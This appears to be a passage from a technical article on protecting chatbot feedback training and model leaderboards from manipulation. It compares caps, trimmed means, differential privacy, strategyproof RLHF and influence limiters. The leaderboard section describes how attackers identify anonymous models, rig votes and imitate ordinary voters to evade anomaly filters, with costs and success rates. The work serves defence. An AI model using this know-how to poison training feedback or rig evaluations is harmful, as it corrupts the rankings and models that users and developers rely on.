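The simplest limit is a cap. If user $u$ has given $n_u$ ratings and the cap is $m$, each of those ratings gets the weight

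$$\min\Big(1, \frac{m}{n_u}\Big)$$

so one user's ratings never count for more than $m$ in total. A cap of 1 gives every user equal weight, which reduced the steering user's share in the earlier example to about a thousandth.

Capping each user's weight loses less information than the number of discounted ratings suggests, because repeated ratings from one person mostly reveal that person's taste. Suppose that, for one kind of answer, the variance within each user's ratings is four times the variance between users' averages. The most precise estimate of the overall average then weights each user in proportion to $1/(1+4/n_u)$, where $n_u$ is the number of ratings from user $u$. A user with 100 ratings gets only about five times the weight of a user with one.

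But a cap applies to accounts, not people. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) works out what this means for an attacker who needs $N$ actions, such as votes, on a site that allows $m$ per account. Apart from preparation, the attack costs

$$\Big\lceil \frac{N}{m} \Big\rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\, c_{\text{action}}$$

If accounts are free, a lower cap does not make it more expensive for a rater to get around the limit with extra accounts. Requiring a phone number or an established social-media profile, which most honest users already have, makes each extra account more expensive. The requirement also ends anonymity, which may change how people use the site. The paper suggests setting the cap, $m$, from ordinary users' activity, for instance at the median, but a cap at the median would restrict nearly half of the honest users.

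### Medians and trimmed means

Robust aggregation limits the effect of extreme values. Let $a_u$ be user $u$'s average rating of an answer, and sort these averages from $a_{(1)}$ to $a_{(U)}$. The median is the middle one. A trimmed mean drops the $h$ lowest and the $h$ highest and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{U-2h}\sum_{i=h+1}^{U-h} a_{(i)}$$

If no more than $h$ users are hostile, the result always lies between the lowest and highest honest values. This guarantees little for thumbs-up/down ratings, because honest ratings already range from 0 to 1. It is more useful for unbounded quantities, such as the change each user's ratings would make to the model's weights.

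The Pell Grant example, in which mentioning the grant gave 20% of users 10 points and took 1 from everyone else, shows how limiting each rater's weight can hurt minorities. Trimming 10% of users from each end reduces the average gain from 1.2 points to about 0.4. Trimming 20% removes every user who benefits, so the average falls to −1, which is also the median. A company that used the 20% trim or the median would stop mentioning the grant, even if users could report exactly how much it mattered to them.

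On a single scale, such as the length of an answer, the median also removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the median request is 200 words, someone who wants 150 can't lower it by asking for 10. *Safe Voting* (2020) describes a variant that Shahaf and colleagues designed to resist fake accounts. The variant favours the status quo by discarding some of the votes furthest from it.

Suppose answers are now 200 words long, and 100 accounts each ask for either 150 or 300. If the median is 300, the rule drops 20 of the accounts that asked for 300 and takes the median again. Answers get longer only if the new median is still above 200, so more than 60 accounts must want the change. If 20 accounts are fake, a majority of the 80 real users (more than 40) must still want it. According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), rules of this kind can still let real voters change the status quo when up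 to a third of the voters are fake. But users whom the current model serves badly then need far more than a bare majority to change it.

### Differential privacy for whole users

Researchers developed differential privacy to hide whether a dataset includes any particular person. The same guarantee limits how much that person can change the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two logs that differ only in one user's records, however many there are. A randomised training method $M$ has user-level differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

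$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose that without an attacker, training has a 5% chance of producing a model that prefers a certain false answer. At $\varepsilon = 1$, one attacker can raise this chance to at most 14%, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 2$ the limit is 37%, and at $\varepsilon = 3$ it passes 100% and guarantees nothing.

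A common way to achieve this is to shrink large updates and add noise. If $g_u$ is the change to the weights that user $u$'s ratings call for, each training step uses

$$\frac{1}{U}\Big[\sum_u g_u \min\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_u \rVert}\Big) + \text{noise}\Big]$$

Each user can contribute at most $C$ to a step, and the noise has a standard deviation of $zC$ in every direction. With $z = 10$, ten users who all want the same change can at most match one standard deviation of the noise in that step. The method therefore hides a lone attacker's influence, but it can also hide a need that only a few people share.

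A rater who uses several accounts multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of accounts. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per account, 10 accounts together have the same limit as one user at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 30 accounts have no useful limit in this example.

Private preference tuning has so far made more progress on protecting single records than whole users. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) came close to ordinary DPO's performance while protecting each record, but left protection of whole users to future work. Someone with 100 ratings has 100 times the $\varepsilon$ of a single record, so the limit on their influence is much looser. Combining the method with a cap on ratings per user would help. With at most ten ratings per user and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each, a user's total would be at most $\varepsilon = 1$.

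Typical privacy settings are also too loose to stop an attacker. In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) improved alignment quality by up to 15% over existing private methods at $\varepsilon$ between 2 and 5. Even if those values applied to whole users, one person could multiply the probability of an outcome by about 7 at $\varepsilon = 2$ and about 148 at $\varepsilon = 5$.

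### Removing the incentive to lie

Strategyproof preference learning tries to make honesty each rater's best choice. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no rater can expect a better policy, by their own standards, from giving false ratings. With $J_i$ as the value of a policy to rater $i$, the condition is

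$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\hat\pi(\text{honest}_i, \text{others})\big)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[J_i\big(\hat\pi(\text{false}_i, \text{others})\big)\big]$$

whatever the other raters report.

Ordinary methods fail this test. In one of the team's examples, answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, while answer B is worth 0.75 to one and nothing to the other. A method that maximises the average value chooses A, which averages 0.5 to B's 0.375. If the rater who prefers B pretends that A is worthless, A's average falls to 0.25 and the method chooses B.

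With $k$ raters, a fully strategyproof method can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average value, which is 10% for ten raters. More data doesn't raise this limit. The proof treats preference learning as an election and applies a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, which implies that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can be terrible for almost everyone. The limit describes the worst case, and a strategyproof method could do much better when raters mostly agree.

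Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves raters a small incentive to lie. Their method assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and warmth. It estimates the weights separately for each rater and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all plausible sets of medians.

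Let $d$ be the number of features and $n$ the number of ratings per rater. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the most that rater $i$ can gain by lying, and the policy's shortfall from the best average value, are

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa_i$ is large when rater $i$'s examples give poor coverage of the possible policies, and $\kappa^*$ measures the worst rater's coverage of the best policy alone. Quadrupling the number of ratings per person halves the possible gain from lying.

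These guarantees suit a small panel better than a log of product feedback. With ten times as many raters, each would have to give 100 times as many ratings to keep the last term the same, but chatbots have millions of users who rarely rate anything. The analysis also assumes that a policy can vary each feature independently, and that the median of people's tastes is close to the average, which it isn't in the Pell Grant example.

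The most important difference is that raters in this model receive a fixed set of examples. They can lie about which response is better but can't affect $\kappa_i$, which depends only on the examples. A chatbot user who writes the prompts can affect $\kappa_i$, and could leave gaps in the examples where a false rating would be most useful.

### Letting raters earn influence

A fixed cap on each rater's weight limits careful raters as much as people who click at random. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), instead describe an algorithm that gives each rater very little influence at first and more as their ratings improve predictions.

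Suppose the system predicts a 60% chance that a user will like a film, and another person's rating would raise this to 70%. If the user likes the film, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.09, and the rater gains 0.07 in credit. If not, the error rises from 0.36 to 0.49, and the rater loses 0.13. The algorithm limits each rating's influence so that the rater can never lose more than their accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance, $c/n$. With an allowance of 0.001, a new rater could raise the 60% prediction by less than 0.1 percentage points.

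Each account can therefore do at most $c/n$ of net damage, and an attacker with up to $n$ accounts can do at most $c$. The drawback is that the system ignores some useful ratings from honest newcomers. This loss grows with $\log(n/c)$, so with $c = 1$, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand only doubles it. Resnick and Sami also prove that no method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, because an informed newcomer is hard to tell from a random one at first. To resist an unlimited number of accounts, a system would have to ignore everyone.

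The algorithm needs later ratings from a particular person, or from a group who receive the same recommendations, to determine whether earlier raters helped. A shared chatbot has no obvious person or group to fill this role. If the company uses the average user, people with minority tastes will seem uninformative and never gain much influence. An attacker could also build up influence on easy questions and use it on one that matters, because the limit applies to total error regardless of subject.

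*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* avoids the problem with minorities in a different setting, where users repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. But those groups can avoid each other, whereas the same training affects all users of a shared model.

### Vote-rigging on model leaderboards

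Public leaderboards are the best test of these limits so far. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes. The voter influences both the responses and their ratings, as a user does in a chatbot's feedback log.

Hiding which model wrote a response offers little protection against vote manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested simple classifiers based only on which words a response contains. With well-chosen prompts, they identified a target model with over 95% accuracy. The team then added hostile votes to a simulation built from about 1.7 million real votes. In the table, "interactions" include prompts where the attacker didn't vote because the target model hadn't appeared.

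| Change in rank | Hostile votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A rater can raise a target model's rank by voting against its rivals, even in comparisons where the target doesn't appear. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used this strategy in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, and some models rose with only hundreds of rigged votes. In simulations with 20,000 extra votes and known model identities, the strategy raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for votes only in comparisons that included the target. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

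Voters may be able to raise a model's rank without lying. *Leaderboard Hacking* simulated people who voted honestly but chose prompts in a language that suited their favourite model. Up to 10,000 such votes on Hungarian prompts, about 10% of the dataset, moved one model from 33rd to 18th. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset, unlike in the poisoning attacks where a near-constant number of samples was enough.

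Close scores make rankings fragile even without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change Chatbot Arena's top model. Those votes were selected for their influence, so removing the same number at random would have far less effect. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were more robust. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that if 10% of votes are hostile or low-quality, a model's rank can shift by up to five places.

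All these attacks were simulated, and in early 2025 Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempt to rig its ranking. It already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and more bot tests. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

It is hard to decide what such filters should count as anomalous. One proposed test flags a user whose votes would be very unlikely for an ordinary voter, with a threshold that wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary voters. Honest people with unusual tastes are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Attackers can imitate ordinary voters when their target isn't involved. Min and colleagues found that casting about 20% of votes normally cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.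 A site could publish slightly inaccurate scores to detect imitators, who would copy the errors, but honest readers would then get a less accurate ranking.

Another proposal is to reject or downweight repeated prompts, so that an attacker has to train a new classifier for each one. Without any defences, preparing the attack cost about $440. At an estimated $2.20 per new prompt, moving a model from 5th to 1st would cost about $450,000. But that estimate may be far too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts that weren't in its training data.

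Filtering individual votes also helped only partly. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted a clear historical favourite, their best strategies still gained at least six places.

Honest votes on selected prompts need a different defence. *Leaderboard Hacking* proposes grouping similar prompts and giving the groups equal weight, so flooding one group has little effect. But this also gives more weight to each vote in a rare group. If 40 languages have equal weight and one has only 20 of 100,000 votes, each of those 20 counts 125 times as much as it would if all votes counted equally.

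Arena also corrects for the conversation that precedes a vote. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons, and found that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. It now estimates this advantage and removes it from the scores. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site also reweights votes to correct for how often each model appears. Neither correction limits what kinds of prompts people write.

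### Which defence stops whom?

| Defence | One hostile user | Many coordinated accounts | Honest users with unusual aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or equal weight per user | Gets one person's share | Each account adds a share | Keep an ordinary share |
| Median or trimmed mean | Has little effect | Can succeed once they outnumber the trimmed users, or reach half for a median | Can lose all influence if they are few |
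| User-level differential privacy | Has little effect if $\varepsilon$ is small | Weaken the limit with each account | May be lost in the noise |
| Pessimistic median | Gains little by lying about fixed examples | Face no guaranteed limit | Can lose out to the median |
| Influence limiter | Does at most $c/n$ net damage | Do at most $c$, up to $n$ accounts | Earn influence only if the judge shares their taste |
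| Anomaly filter | Risks detection | Can imitate ordinary voters | Risk removal |
| Equal weight per prompt group | Gains little by flooding one group | Can target rare groups | Gain weight if their prompts form a group |

A cap on each rater's weight is the easiest protection against one person to implement and the least unfair to minorities, so it makes sense to start there and then work on making it hard for one person to create many accounts. If 50 coordinated accounts and 50 honest people with the same rare need send similar prompts and leave identical ratings, any rule that uses only those records, however strict, must treat them alike. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as verified identities, independent raters' judgments or proof that the advice worked.
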